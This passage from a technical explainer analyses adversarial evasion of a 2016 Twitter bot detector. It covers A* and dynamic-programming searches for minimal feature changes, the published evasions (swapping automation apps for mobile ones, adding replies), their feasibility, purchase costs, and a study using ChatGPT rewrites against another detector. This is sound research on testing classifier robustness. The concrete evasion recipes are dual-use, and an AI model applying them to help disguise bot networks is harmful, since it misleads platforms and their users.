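For a linear model, the continuous distance from the previous section provides such a figure: $h(x) = |f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_\infty$, the size of the score divided by that of the largest weight. For any list that already meets the goal, $h$ is 0. The formula never overestimates the remaining cost, for the following reasons:

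1. A single change turns one bit off and another on. It alters the score by the sum of each bit's weight times that bit's change, which can't exceed the largest weight times the total change in the bits. That total is the cost of the link.
2. Adding this up along a path shows that the whole path alters the score by at most the largest weight times the path cost.
3. A bot with score $f(x)$ below 0 has to gain at least $|f(x)|$ to reach the threshold.
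4. The path cost times the largest weight must therefore be at least $|f(x)|$. Dividing by the largest weight gives the formula.

For the high-confidence attack, the required gain is $1.1 - f(x)$ instead of $|f(x)|$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Kulynych and colleagues prove a more general version of the result, using only the fact that no path through the graph is shorter than the straight line. Their version also works for other distance measures, and for non-linear models if the tester can compute a lower bound on the continuous distance.

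In the example, the largest weight is 0.9, so the bound at the start is 2.55 / 0.9 = 2.83. The true cost is 6. The bound is loose because it is calculated with a gain of 0.9 per unit of cost, or 1.8 per change, but no change gains more than 1.3.

A tighter bound uses the largest actual jump in $f$ between neighbouring buckets or between an app's two states. If that jump is $J$, each change has a cost of 2 and moves $f(x)$ by at most $J$, so the remaining cost is at least $2|f(x)|/J$. In the example, this is 5.1 / 1.3 = 3.92. Since $J$ is at most twice the largest weight, this bound is never worse than the original. The two are equal if the largest weight belongs to an app category whose two bits have equal and opposite weights.

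### A*

The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") uses such a bound to decide which list to expand next. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. No road is shorter than the straight line, so the airline distance to the destination is a lower bound on the driving that remains. A* orders its queue by the sum of two numbers:

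$$\text{priority}(x) = g(x) + h(x)$$

$g(x)$ is the lowest cost of any path found so far to $x$, and $h(x)$ is the estimated remaining cost. If $h$ is 0 everywhere, A* becomes uniform-cost search.

A* returns a minimum-cost path whenever $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the minimum cost is 6. Until the search ends, the queue contains a list on a minimum-cost path that the program has reached at the lowest possible cost. Because $h$ doesn't overestimate the cost remaining from that list, the list's priority is at most 6. A "human" list that cost 8 to reach has a priority of 8, so the program won't remove it from the queue before the first list.

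Hart and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm with the same information and guarantee expands fewer nodes. This result requires the estimate to be consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than the length of a link when the search crosses it. The bound for linear models is consistent, by the first step of the proof above.

A* can expand far fewer lists than uniform-cost search. In trickster's toy example, an account with 15 tweets and 5 likes can become "human" at a cost of 10, by deleting ten tweets. Uniform-cost search has to expand all 100 lists that cost less than 10, including some with a negative number of likes, which the manual's code doesn't forbid. But each unit of cost narrows the gap between tweets and likes by at most one, so the gap is a valid lower bound on the remaining cost. With that bound, A* deletes one tweet at a time and expands only 10 lists.

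The gain is smaller in the four-feature example. After expanding the starting list, A* has four candidates:

| Change | Score | Cost so far | Lower bound on the rest | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the automation app | −1.35 | 2 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Replies up one bucket | −1.85 | 2 | 2.06 | 4.06 |
| Tweets down one bucket | −1.95 | 2 | 2.17 | 4.17 |
| Age up one bucket | −2.45 | 2 | 2.72 | 4.72 |

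A* first expands the list without the automation app. The best continuation from there, also changing replies by one step, has a priority of 4.72. Changing replies alone has a lower priority value, 4.06, so A* goes back and expands that list next. The step-by-step approach can't go back. The list with the app dropped and age up one bucket has a priority of 5.39, and expanding it produces the three-change solution, with a priority of exactly 6. The step-by-step approach's third list, with a score of −0.05, also has a path cost of 6, but its priority is 6.06, so it comes later in the queue.

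A* expands 13 lists here, compared with 14 to 26 for uniform-cost search. With the tighter bound it expands 10.

### Trading the guarantee for speed

Weighted A* multiplies the lower bound by a number $\varepsilon$ greater than 1, so the priority becomes $g(x) + \varepsilon h(x)$. The search then tries lists that look close to the threshold sooner, even if they cost more to reach. Because the inflated estimate may be too high, the result may not have the minimum cost, but it costs at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum. As in A*, the queue always contains some list on a minimum-cost path. The weighted priority of that list is at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum cost, so no "human" list that costs more than that can come out first.

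With a weight of 2, weighted A* finds the three-change solution to the example after 8 or 9 expansions, depending on how it breaks ties. With a weight of 5, it needs 4 expansions but returns a four-change solution. That solution has a path cost of 8, which is 1.33 times the minimum of 6 and well within the guaranteed factor of 5.

Weighted A* usually finds much better solutions than its guarantee requires. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) ran it on 568 planning problems with six ways of estimating the remaining cost. For five of the six, the median solution was optimal at every weight they tried, up to 16. Even at a weight of 16, no solution cost more than four times the minimum.

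Once the search has ended, a tester can also compute a tighter guarantee. Holte and colleagues show that, when the estimate is consistent, the tester can get one by dividing the cost of the solution by the lowest unweighted priority still in the queue. In the example with a weight of 5, the lowest is 4.06, for the list that changes only replies, so the solution costs at most 8 / 4.06 = 1.97 times the minimum. Every path cost in this graph is an even number, so the minimum is 6 or 8, and the tester knows from one quick search that the account needs either three or four changes.

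A higher weight usually speeds up the search, but Wilt and Ruml found exceptions in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?* (2012). On some puzzles and route-planning problems, a search that relied entirely on the estimate expanded more nodes than plain A\*. They found that such a search is fast if the estimate is extremely accurate or correlates strongly with the number of steps that remain. When every change has the same cost, the estimate is meant to reflect that number. Unequal costs weaken this connection because a low-cost route may take many steps. A tester who assigns unequal costs should therefore check that a higher weight saves time.

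Hill climbing goes further and keeps only the best neighbour at each point. It needs very little memory, but it can't go back and has no guarantee. In a graph where all changes cost the same, it is the step-by-step approach from the start of this section, and it returns four changes for the example. *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search* (Wissow, Yu and Ruml, 2024) describes it as the narrowest form of beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates at each depth. Both methods can fail to find a solution that exists. In the paper's tests, beam searches did badly on problems with dead ends. The full Twitter graph has no dead ends because every step is reversible, but a graph in which age or tweets can only increase may have them.

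Hill climbing finds the smallest set of changes if only one direction helps in each feature and each further step in that direction gains no more than the one before, because the largest gains are then always available first. In the example, replies (0.7 then 0.2) and tweets (0.6 then 0.2) meet this condition, but age (0.1 then 1.3) does not. A detector with 20 separately weighted buckets per feature could easily have gains that increase as they do for age.

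### An exact answer without searching the graph

Kulynych and colleagues search the graph, but a simpler method works because their detector's score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, and every change counts as one step. The task is to divide a given number of steps among the features so that the score shifts as far as possible in the attacker's favor. Dynamic programming solves this exactly by building the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones.

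For each feature $j$, let $g_j(t)$ be the largest gain available within $t$ steps of its starting bucket. For age in the example, this is 0.1 for one step and 1.4 for two. Then let $G_j(n)$ be the best gain from the first $j$ features with $n$ steps in total. The tester adds one feature at a time and tries every way of splitting the steps between the new feature and the earlier ones:

$$G_j(n) = \max_{0 \le t \le n} \left[ G_{j-1}(n-t) + g_j(t) \right], \qquad G_0(n) = 0$$

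The example produces this table of best gains:

| Features included | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replies, tweets | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Replies, tweets, age | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| All four | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The tester fills in the three-step entry of the last row with the larger of two gains. Leaving the app alone and using all three steps on the other features gains 2.1. Dropping the app and using the other two steps on those features gains 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6, so the entry is 2.6.

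The last row shows the fewest steps needed for any threshold. The basic attack needs a gain of 2.55, which takes at least three steps. Reaching 75% "human" needs a gain of 2.55 + 1.10 = 3.65. Four steps gain at most 3.3, so the high-confidence attack takes five, ending at a score of 1.35, or 79%. If the tester also records which split was best in each comparison, the table shows which changes to make. The best two-step plan drops the app and raises replies, while the best three-step plan drops the app and raises age twice. Adding a step to the best plan for a smaller budget therefore does not always produce the best plan for a larger one.

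This method is exact because the table covers every possible division of the steps, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. The score depends only on where each feature ends up, and the number of changes is the total distance the features move.

This method is also fast. The Twitter detector has eleven numeric features with up to 20 buckets each and six app categories, so any two lists of feature values differ by at most 11 × 19 + 6 = 215 changes. Filling in the whole table takes about 50,000 additions per account, and the tester can stop at the first column that meets the goal. When every change counts equally, a tester working with this linear model can therefore guarantee the smallest set of changes without sacrificing speed.

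The same approach works with unequal costs if they come in whole units, such as cents, which then replace steps. It fails when features don't contribute separately, as in a decision tree or a neural network, where the effect of a change in replies can depend on the account's age. Rules that link features cause a similar problem. For example, when an account drops its only automation app, its total number of apps must also fall. The tester can combine a few linked features into one, but searching the graph is simpler when there are many links.

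### Rerunning the example with stricter rules

The three-change solution requires the account to move up two age buckets, which could take months. To find out what an operator can do now, a tester can hold age fixed by removing its steps. The best gains for one to five steps are then 1.2, 1.9, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9. The basic attack now takes four changes instead of three, and 75% cannot be reached, because changing everything except age gains only 2.9 of the required 3.65.

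Two plans tie at four changes each. Both drop the app, raise replies one step and lower tweets one step, and the fourth change is a second step in either replies or tweets. A search program returns whichever plan it reaches first. If a tester counts how often each feature changes across many accounts, the counts will partly reflect how the program breaks ties unless the tester records all the tied plans.

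Suppose the rules also forbid deleting tweets, so the tweet count can't fall. Only replies and the app can still change. Together they can gain at most 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, which takes the account to −0.45, or 39% "human", so no adversarial example exists under these rules. Uniform-cost search and A* both establish this by emptying the queue after checking only six lists.

Forbidding tweet deletion while still allowing account age to change doesn't affect the three-change solution, because that solution doesn't involve tweets. Whether a restriction makes it harder for this account to evade the classifier therefore depends on which other changes are still allowed.

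### Results on the Twitter accounts

Kulynych and colleagues compared the methods on the 41 test accounts that the detector labelled "bot". A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search in the basic attack and 2 to 31 times fewer in the high-confidence attack. The high-confidence searches took up to 100 times as long as the basic ones, as expected given how fast the graph grows with distance.

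Uniform-cost search sometimes finished sooner than A* despite making more expansions, because A* has to compute the lower bound for each list. The researchers attribute this to their Python implementation. That is plausible for a linear model, where a program can update the score after each change by adding the difference between two weights.

Weighted A* saved far more time. A weight of 5 cut the runtime by three orders of magnitude in the basic attack. The savings cost almost nothing in accuracy:

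| Method | Guarantee | Highest cost in the basic attack | Highest cost in the high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search, A* | Minimum cost | Minimum | Minimum |
| Weighted A*, weights 2 to 10 | At most the weight times the minimum | Minimum | 1.2 times the minimum |
| Hill climbing | None | Minimum | 1.2 times the minimum |

The 2018 version of the study tested weighted A* on the full dataset rather than on 41 accounts. With a weight of 5, the search was about 100 times faster and still found the minimum for every account. With a weight of 1,000, the result was never more than 1.5 times the minimum.

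Hill climbing's results are more surprising, since it has no guarantee and fails on the four-feature example. But the basic attack took only 2.2 changes on average, so the search had few chances to make a mistake. If a single change is enough, hill climbing always finds it. It fails mainly when a feature has to pass through an unhelpful bucket to reach a helpful one. That seems rare here, since only one account in the ten published examples has a feature that moved by more than one bucket. Still, a method that succeeds on all 41 accounts could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

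As a baseline, the researchers ran a random search ten times, and its solutions had up to 11 times the minimum cost. This result doesn't fit their description of the search, which they say was A* with random numbers between 0 and 2 in place of the lower bound. Each change adds 2 to the cost, so a random number in that range can't make the search examine a list after one that is more than one change further from the start. The search could therefore exceed the minimum by at most one change. The factor of 11 probably comes from a search that ignored the cost so far, and it shows only that undirected searching can produce solutions far above the minimum cost.

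The choice of distance affects how much the lower bound helps. Kulynych and colleagues tried three versions, each with its own link cost:

| Distance | Cost of one change | Average lower bound | Bound in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| $L_2$ | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| $L_\infty$ | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

All three describe the same graph, because every change still counts equally. But the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ bounds average much less than one change, so A* has to expand nearly every list at one distance before moving on to the next, as uniform-cost search does. With those bounds, A* expanded somewhat fewer lists than uniform-cost search but took just as long.

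Non-linear models are harder because the formula no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound. Kulynych and colleagues tested a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, which also classified 88% of the test accounts correctly. They replaced the weights in the formula with the slope of the model's score at each list. This approximation can overestimate the remaining cost, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum, but every solution matched the minimum that uniform-cost search found. A* expanded far fewer lists, but computing the slopes took so long that the search was no faster overall until the weight exceeded 2.

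Later work suggests that hill climbing is riskier when some changes cost more than others. Kireev and colleagues compared a greedy search, which picks the change with the best gain per unit of cost, with uniform-cost search on records of card payments. Across three kinds of model, the median greedy solution was optimal and the average one cost 1.8 times the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one did not change how often the search succeeded.

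The spread of costs probably explains the outliers. In that study, changing the device type costs $0.10 and changing the payment card type costs $20, so one unnecessary card change can multiply the cost by 200. In the Twitter graph, an unnecessary change adds only one to the count. A tester who uses greedy search with unequal costs can run uniform-cost search on a sample of the accounts to see how far the greedy results are from the minimum.

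## Which features change, and whether the altered account could exist

Kulynych and colleagues searched for changes that would make the April 2016 detector relabel each of the 41 test accounts it had labelled "bot". The label switched to "human" after an average of 2.2 changes (standard deviation 1.6). Raising the detector's confidence in "human" to 75% took an average of 3.9 changes (standard deviation 2.7). The researchers report similar results for accounts with more followers.

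The high-confidence attack requires a score about 1.1 points higher than the basic attack does. Gaining those points took 1.7 extra changes, or about 0.65 points per change. In the published basic attacks that show both a starting and a final probability, each change gained between 0.8 and 1.2 points on average. The extra changes probably gain less because the search has already used the most effective ones.

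Some of the 41 accounts probably belonged to people, and for those a switch to "human" corrects a mistake instead of evading the detector. The detector was 88% accurate, so it mislabelled 15 or 16 of the 129 test accounts. If 35% of the test accounts were bots, as the 65% baseline suggests, about six of the 41 were human. These six have little effect on the average number of changes. Even if each needed only one change, the other 35 accounts would average 2.4.

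### The ten published accounts

Kulynych and colleagues published ten accounts before and after the basic attack. Four are below, with some bucket edges rounded. A single range means the feature stayed in its bucket.

| | Account A | Account B | Account C | Account D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "human" | 12.1% → 54.5% | 5.0% → at least 50% | 1.0% → 51.3% | 0.4% → 50.1% |
| Posting apps | other, browser, mobile → browser, mobile | marketing → mobile, social media management | automation → mobile, social media management | other → mobile, social media management |
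| Tweets | 6–7 | 55.6–766 → 27–55.6 | 13–16 | 55.6–766 → 27–55.6 |
| Retweets | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Replies | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 → 1–2 | 0–1 → 1–2 |
| Links | 5–6 | 56–806 | 12–16 | 56–806 → 24.2–56 |
| Favourites (normalised) | 52–208 → 208–476 | 772–1,165 | 4–52 | 4–52 |
| Lists (normalised) | 0.011–0.014 | 0.050–0.096 | 0.050–0.096 | 0.050–0.096 |
| Age in days | 2,128–2,264 | 1,384–1,492 | 1,177–1,270 → 1,270–1,384 | 1,177–1,270 → 1,270–1,384 |
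| Changes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Account A needs the least work. It stops using an app in the "other" category and moves up one bucket in favourites. Account D needs the most changes of the ten. It drops one app category, adds two, posts fewer tweets and links, writes at least one more reply and gets older.

Across all ten accounts, the changes are as follows:

| Change | Accounts | Atomic changes |
|---|---|---|
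| Posting apps switched on or off | 10 | 23 |
| Replies up | 6 | 6 |
| Tweets down | 4 | 4 |
| List subscriptions up or down | 3 | 4 |
| Retweets down | 2 | 2 |
| Age up | 2 | 2 |
| Links down | 2 | 2 |
| Favourites up | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 44 |

Four features stayed the same in every example: likes per tweet, retweets per tweet, the amount of uploaded media and the total number of apps.

These ten accounts were harder to disguise than most, needing an average of 4.4 changes, twice the average for the 41 test accounts. If all ten are among the 41, the remaining 31 averaged about 1.5 changes, and at least 14 of them needed only one. The table includes no single-change evasions, though these may be the most common kind.

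### Why posting apps dominate

All ten accounts end up using a mobile app, and none keeps an automation, marketing or "other" app. Eight add the mobile category (the other two already had it), and five add social media management. In effect, the search swaps apps that the model associates with bots for apps it associates with people.

Kulynych and colleagues don't print the model's weights, but readers can infer something about them from the published probabilities. Each weight is the same for every account, so a change that two accounts share moves both their scores by the same number of points.

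Account D starts at a score of −5.46 and ends just above 0, so its seven changes raise its score by 5.46 points in total. Another published account, E, also posts only from "other" apps. It starts at 1.7% "human", a score of −4.03, and becomes "human" with four of account D's changes: dropping "other", adding mobile, adding social media management and moving up one bucket in replies. Those four changes must therefore add at least 4.03 points, which leaves at most 1.43 points for account D's fewer tweets, fewer links and greater age. On average, the four app and reply changes add at least 1.0 point each, and the other three add less than 0.5 each.

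The same reasoning can rank the three dropped app categories by how much an account gains from dropping them. Account F posts only from marketing apps, starts at a score of −3.68 and needs five changes. Dropping marketing, adding the two new categories and raising replies must therefore gain less than 3.68 points, or the search would have found that these four changes were enough. The same four changes with "other" dropped instead of marketing gain at least 4.03 points, so dropping "other" is worth at least 0.35 points more than dropping marketing.

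Dropping automation raises the score the most. Account B, which also posts only from marketing apps, starts at −2.94 and needs four changes, so dropping marketing, adding mobile and raising replies must together add less than 2.94 points. Account F makes those three changes, also lowers its tweets and links, and gains 3.85 points in total, so the tweet and link changes must together add more than 0.9 points. Account D makes both the tweet and link changes, and account C makes neither. Their other changes are the same, except that C drops automation and D drops "other". Since D gains just 0.81 points more than C, dropping automation must add at least roughly 0.1 points more than dropping "other".

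The reply feature matters mainly at the bottom of its range. Eight of the ten accounts start with zero or one reply, and six of these move up to the next bucket, which contains only the count 2, by writing one or two more replies a month. They probably change because the model gives the lowest reply bucket a weight that points strongly towards "bot". The two accounts that start with 18 or more replies keep them.

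List subscriptions do not change in a consistent direction. One account moves up one bucket, from about 0.004 to 0.005, another moves down one, and a third moves down two. Changes can go either way because each bucket has its own weight. Each weight is based on only about 58 training accounts, so some weights may reflect chance differences, which the search will exploit as readily as real ones.

The tally also depends partly on the choice of 20 buckets and on which of several equally short solutions the search happened to return. For example, the solution for Account B lowers the tweet count and leaves replies at 0–1, but raising replies instead might have worked as well.

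### Whether the features fit together

Because the search changes features independently, it can combine values that no single account could have. The published table is detailed enough to check for some of these conflicts.

In five accounts, including B, C and D, the number of app categories grows from one to two while the total number of apps stays in the same bucket. Two categories require at least two apps, so the change is impossible if the account started with one app and its bucket contains only 1. The change is possible if the account already had several apps in one category and the operator replaced some of them, or if the bucket covers both 1 and 2. The lowest buckets for tweets, retweets and replies each combine the two smallest counts, 0 and 1. If the smallest app count in the data is 1, the same method would combine 1 and 2. The table omits the app counts, so it doesn't show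 whether these altered accounts could exist.

Account A and another like it instead go from three categories to two. This removes at least one app, but the total number of apps stays in the same bucket. The operator could keep the total unchanged by adding a second browser or mobile app. Otherwise the total may fall into a lower bucket, and the effect of that on the score is unknown.

Account B's tweet and link counts are also hard to reconcile. After the attack, it has at most 55 tweets but still has at least 57 links. Links in retweets and replies evidently count too, because another published account has at most one tweet and 17 to 24 links. But account B can have at most 57 posts of all kinds, so either every post would need a link or some would need several. One of the automation accounts has nearly the same problem. An operator who normally puts one link in each tweet would lose links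 along with the tweets.

If account B lost links as well as tweets, its "human" probability would rise further, which would help the operator. Account D moves its links down by exactly the same step, and the search would have included that step only if it raised the score. The exact list of changes in the table may be unlikely, but a more natural version of the account also gets past the detector. Account D's operator could make both reductions by posting fewer tweets that contain links, so the two changes in the count might be a single action.

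Lowering an account's tweet count can also change its average numbers of likes and retweets per tweet, which stay in their original buckets in the table. The average number of likes stays at zero if nobody has ever liked the account's tweets, and it hardly moves if the count drops from 56 to 55. It rises 14-fold if the account goes from 700 tweets to 50 and keeps all the ones that people liked. Any of these could apply to the four accounts that lower their tweet counts, because they all start in the widest bucket, 55.6–766.

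Accounts C and D also have to get older. The other changes take time too, since an operator who drops an automation app needs a full 30-day window without posts from it, and the account ages 30 days in the meantime. If ages are spread evenly within each bucket, that wait has about a one-in-three chance of moving account C or D into the required age bucket. Among the eight accounts that are supposed to stay in their age bucket, it would push one or two into the next.

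Account D ends only 0.005 points above the threshold, so even a slightly harmful age change could put it below. Account A ends 0.18 above and could lose a few hundredths of a point without crossing it. A tester who has the original data can resolve most of these uncertainties by rebuilding each altered account from a plausible month of posts, recomputing all twelve features and scoring the result.

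### Whether the altered account is still a bot

Kulynych and colleagues assume that a bot remains a bot however its features change. They contrast this with images, where a large enough change can turn a picture into one of something else. The assumption is less safe for this dataset because Gilani and colleagues defined a bot by its use of automation during the month they observed.

Account C initially posts only from automation apps. Suppose its operator stops using them and writes the next month's 16 tweets and two replies by hand, on a phone and in a social media management app. Under the dataset's definition, the account is no longer a bot that month, so the "human" label is correct. The change counts as evasion only if software still controls the account through the new apps, but the feature list is the same in both cases.

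How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. If the owner wants to reduce automated posting, the detector has partly succeeded when an operator has to switch to posting by hand, which takes more work. If the owner wants to find accounts that belong to a coordinated campaign, the account is as much of a problem as before.

Some app switches also disrupt the account more than others. An account can add a category with one post from a new app, but dropping a category means moving every post from it to another category, since a single leftover post would keep it switched on. Of the 23 app switches, 13 add a category and 10 drop one. Each of the ten accounts has one drop, and in eight of them the dropped category was the only one the account used. For those eight, the drop counts as one switch but requires moving all of the account's posts to a different category.

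### Changing follower counts

The April 2016 detector doesn't use an account's follower count as a feature, so it can't show what happens when an operator changes that count. *BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested such changes on a different detector, using accounts from all of Gilani's follower bands.

The detector uses 69 numeric features from an account's profile and tweets, along with the text of up to 200 tweets. A neural network is trained to place each account close to a partly scrambled copy of itself and far from other accounts. A logistic regression then uses these positions to separate bots from humans. On the Gilani accounts, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed bots and false alarms, was 79%, compared with 73% for Botometer.

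Akhtar and colleagues imagined an attacker who controls 1,000 fake accounts and can change seven features:

| Feature | Permitted values | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0–1,000 | The fake accounts can all follow the main one |
| Accounts followed | 0–1,000 | The attacker controls 1,000 accounts |
| Words per tweet | 1–55 | A tweet has at most 280 characters |
| Likes per tweet | 0–1,000 | The fake accounts can all like a tweet |
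| Retweets | 0–200 | The researchers collected 200 tweets per account |
| Most tweets in an hour | Up to 100 | Twitter's limit |
| Most tweets in a day | Up to 200 | The researchers collected 200 tweets per account |

They used URET, the testing software from Eykholt and colleagues, to try combinations of these values on 100 bots and 100 humans. They then repeated the test with 300 accounts:

| Features changed | Labels switched, out of 200 | Labels switched, out of 300 |
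|---|---|---|
| Followers and accounts followed | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Words, likes and retweets | 5 (2.5%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Hourly and daily tweet maximums | 25 (12.5%) | 32 (10.7%) |
| All seven | 8 (4.0%) | 12 (4.0%) |

Changing the numbers of followers and accounts followed almost never worked. The permitted range partly explains this. A thousand extra followers would double the follower count of an account in Gilani's lowest band but add only about 0.01% to an account with 9 million. The detector also uses the ratio of followers to accounts followed and the growth rates of both, which should change when the two counts do, but Akhtar and colleagues don't list these among the altered features. If the software left them unchanged, the test used inconsistent accounts and may have understated the effect of gaining followers.

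In the last row of the table, the attacker can change all seven features, yet the number of successes falls to 8, from 25 when only the two tweet maximums can change. A complete search should succeed at least as often with seven features as with two, because the attacker can still choose to change only the two maximums. Akhtar and colleagues describe the search as covering every combination, but either it missed many solutions or it was required to change features from all three groups. The 4% figure they emphasise is therefore not an upper limit on evasion.

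The success rate counts switches from "human" to "bot" as well as from "bot" to "human", and half of the starting accounts were human, so it isn't quite an evasion rate either. The 25 successes from changing the tweet maximums could mean that anywhere from none to 25% of the bots evaded the detector, depending on how many of those 25 accounts started as bots.

Akhtar and colleagues argue that an operator gains little from changing the tweet maximums because a bot has to post in bursts to create an artificial trend. That may be true of a bot that pushes hashtags, but an account that posts one advertisement every few hours could keep a low hourly maximum without giving anything up.

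Akhtar and colleagues also tested changes to the text by having ChatGPT rewrite the tweets of 20 bots one at a time, then updating the related features, such as the number of words. One bot changed label, after 193 prompts. They conclude that such attacks succeed at most 5% of the time, but one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

These success rates don't show that the detector from Akhtar and colleagues is harder to evade than the April 2016 detector from Kulynych and colleagues. The attack on the 2016 detector could change every feature and used the model's weights, while Akhtar and colleagues allowed changes to only seven features and assumed no access to the weights. Their detector also has no posting-app feature, so the attacker couldn't make the changes that were most effective in the ten published accounts. A fair comparison would use the same accounts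 and allow the same real actions against both detectors.

Akhtar and colleagues collected the profiles and tweets in March 2023, but the labels date from 2016. Some accounts may have changed owner or stopped using automation in those seven years. The researchers also removed 18 of their initial 2,652 accounts because each had both a "bot" and a "human" label.

### Why so few changes are enough

The average may be low because the dataset is simple. If one or two features separate most bots from most humans, an operator needs to change only those features.

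Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that small decision trees, which label an account using at most four yes/no questions, perform well on many Twitter bot datasets. On one popular dataset, a tree that checked only whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was 98% accurate. The human accounts in that dataset came from earlier research on detecting natural disasters through social media. Checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy on another dataset, whose creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

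A bot could evade the earthquake tree with one tweet. This would reveal a quirk in how researchers collected the data, but almost nothing about how bots behave.

The Gilani dataset is less simple than most of the others. A decision tree with three levels of questions labelled 77% of its accounts correctly, nine percentage points below the best published result. Only one of the datasets that Hays and colleagues compared with published results had a larger gap. Giving every account the more common label would be correct for 57% of them, so the tree captures much of the difference between bots and humans, but it still mislabels 23% of the accounts.

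A three-level tree tests at most three features before it labels an account, so an operator who can set those features freely can reach any "human" outcome by changing at most three. The averages for the logistic regression are in the same range, although its changes are bucket steps and app switches, and it depends on more than three features.

A more specific explanation is that the student labellers used posting apps as one of their clues, so the search removes that clue when it replaces an automation service with a mobile app. Over half of the published changes involve posting apps, as expected under this explanation. But posting apps may also be good evidence of automation in their own right, and the same data can't separate the two effects.

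Hays and colleagues also found that patterns in the Gilani data don't carry over to other datasets. They trained a random forest on four features that nearly all the datasets share: followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. They measured its balanced accuracy, which weights bots and humans equally and is 50% for random guessing. The forest scored 71% on held-out Gilani accounts but between 39% and 58% on the other nine datasets. A forest trained on all the other datasets scored 52% on the Gilani data. Hays and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how researchers collected and labelled each dataset.

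The 2.2 changes therefore measure the distance between accounts this model labels "bot" and those it labels "human" in one set of labels from 2016, not how hard it is for bots in general to resemble people. If one feature dominates the evasions, it would be useful to find out how the labellers used it. Repeating the search on a detector trained with independently collected labels would show whether the same weakness recurs.

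### Whether outside detectors can still use these features

An outside detector can use only the data that the platform lets it collect. Akhtar and colleagues limited themselves to 200 tweets per account because of Twitter's restrictions, and they warn that changes to its data interface can make features unavailable. The 2016 dataset and their 2023 collection don't show whether X (formerly Twitter) gives outside researchers access to posting apps and likes in 2026. Before applying the April 2016 results, the owner of an outside detector has to check whether X's current interface still provides each feature.

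If data on posting apps is missing, a tester can't estimate the new minimum number of changes by subtracting the 23 app switches from the 44 published changes. The detector's owner would have to retrain the model without those features, which would change the weights of the other features and every account's starting score. Evading the retrained detector might take more or fewer changes per account, and the detector might also miss more bots before any account is altered. X's own detectors don't depend on what outsiders can collect, because its servers process every post and like.

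## Testing attackers with limited money or no access to the model

The average of 2.2 changes applies to an attacker who can move any feature in either direction and knows every weight in the detector. Real operators have limited budgets and rarely see the model. A tester can measure how much each limit matters by adding it to the search and running it again.

### Paying for each change

Kulynych and colleagues repeated their search with an attacker who buys changes from commercial services. In 2018 these services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could change only the number of tweets, the number of replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet. The attacker could only increase these features, because the researchers assumed an attacker can hire someone to write tweets but not to delete them.

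Each link in the graph now has a price instead of a fixed weight of 2. The researchers calculated it by multiplying the unit price by the gap between the feature's current value and the lower edge of the next bucket. The made-up account from earlier has 18 tweets and the next bucket is 20–27, so moving up takes two more tweets and costs $4. Moving up another bucket, to 27–55.6, takes seven more tweets and costs another $14.

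These prices are lower bounds because an account must at least reach a bucket's lower edge to enter it, and most accounts have to go slightly further. A count of exactly 20 still belongs to the bucket below, so the made-up account needs 21 tweets, and the three new tweets cost $6. Under this rule, moving an account with one reply into the 1–2 bucket costs nothing, although the account has to post a second reply.

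The cost of raising an average depends on how many tweets the account has. Suppose its 18 tweets have nine likes in total, an average of 0.5. Raising the average to 1 takes nine more likes, which cost $0.225. A tester who multiplied the change in the average by the price of a like would get $0.0125, which is 18 times too low. The cheapest evasion in the study cost $0.02, less than the $0.025 price of one like. This could be due to rounding, a bucket edge that falls at a fraction of a like, or the researchers pricing the average directly.

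Many accounts could evade the detector through purchases alone, but far fewer could do so with high confidence:

| Goal | Accounts that could reach it | Lowest price | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% "human" | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| 75% "human" | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

The prices cover only the accounts that succeeded. If the researchers used the same 41 accounts as before, 19% is about eight accounts, which is too few for a reliable average. The highest price is lower for the harder goal because the two rows cover different accounts. Any account that can reach 75% can reach 50% for the same price or less, so the account that needed $281.6 to reach 50% could not have reached 75%.

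Kulynych and colleagues found that purchases were unlikely to flip an account that the detector rated above about 80% "bot". That rating is a score of −1.4, so purchases seem to add no more than about 1.4 points, usually. The high-confidence attack needs 1.1 points beyond the threshold, so purchases would usually be enough only for accounts that start above roughly −0.3, or 43% "human". Few bots start that close to the threshold, which would explain the drop from 70% to 19%. The ten published accounts all start at about 88% "bot" or higher, so money alone would probably have failed for most of them.

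The prices apply only to an operator who buys every change and makes no others. All ten published evasions involved switching posting apps, and an operator can start posting from a phone for free. The $35.7 is therefore a lower bound only on the price of evading through these four features, and evading the detector by other means could cost less.

### What cheap text does to the $2 price

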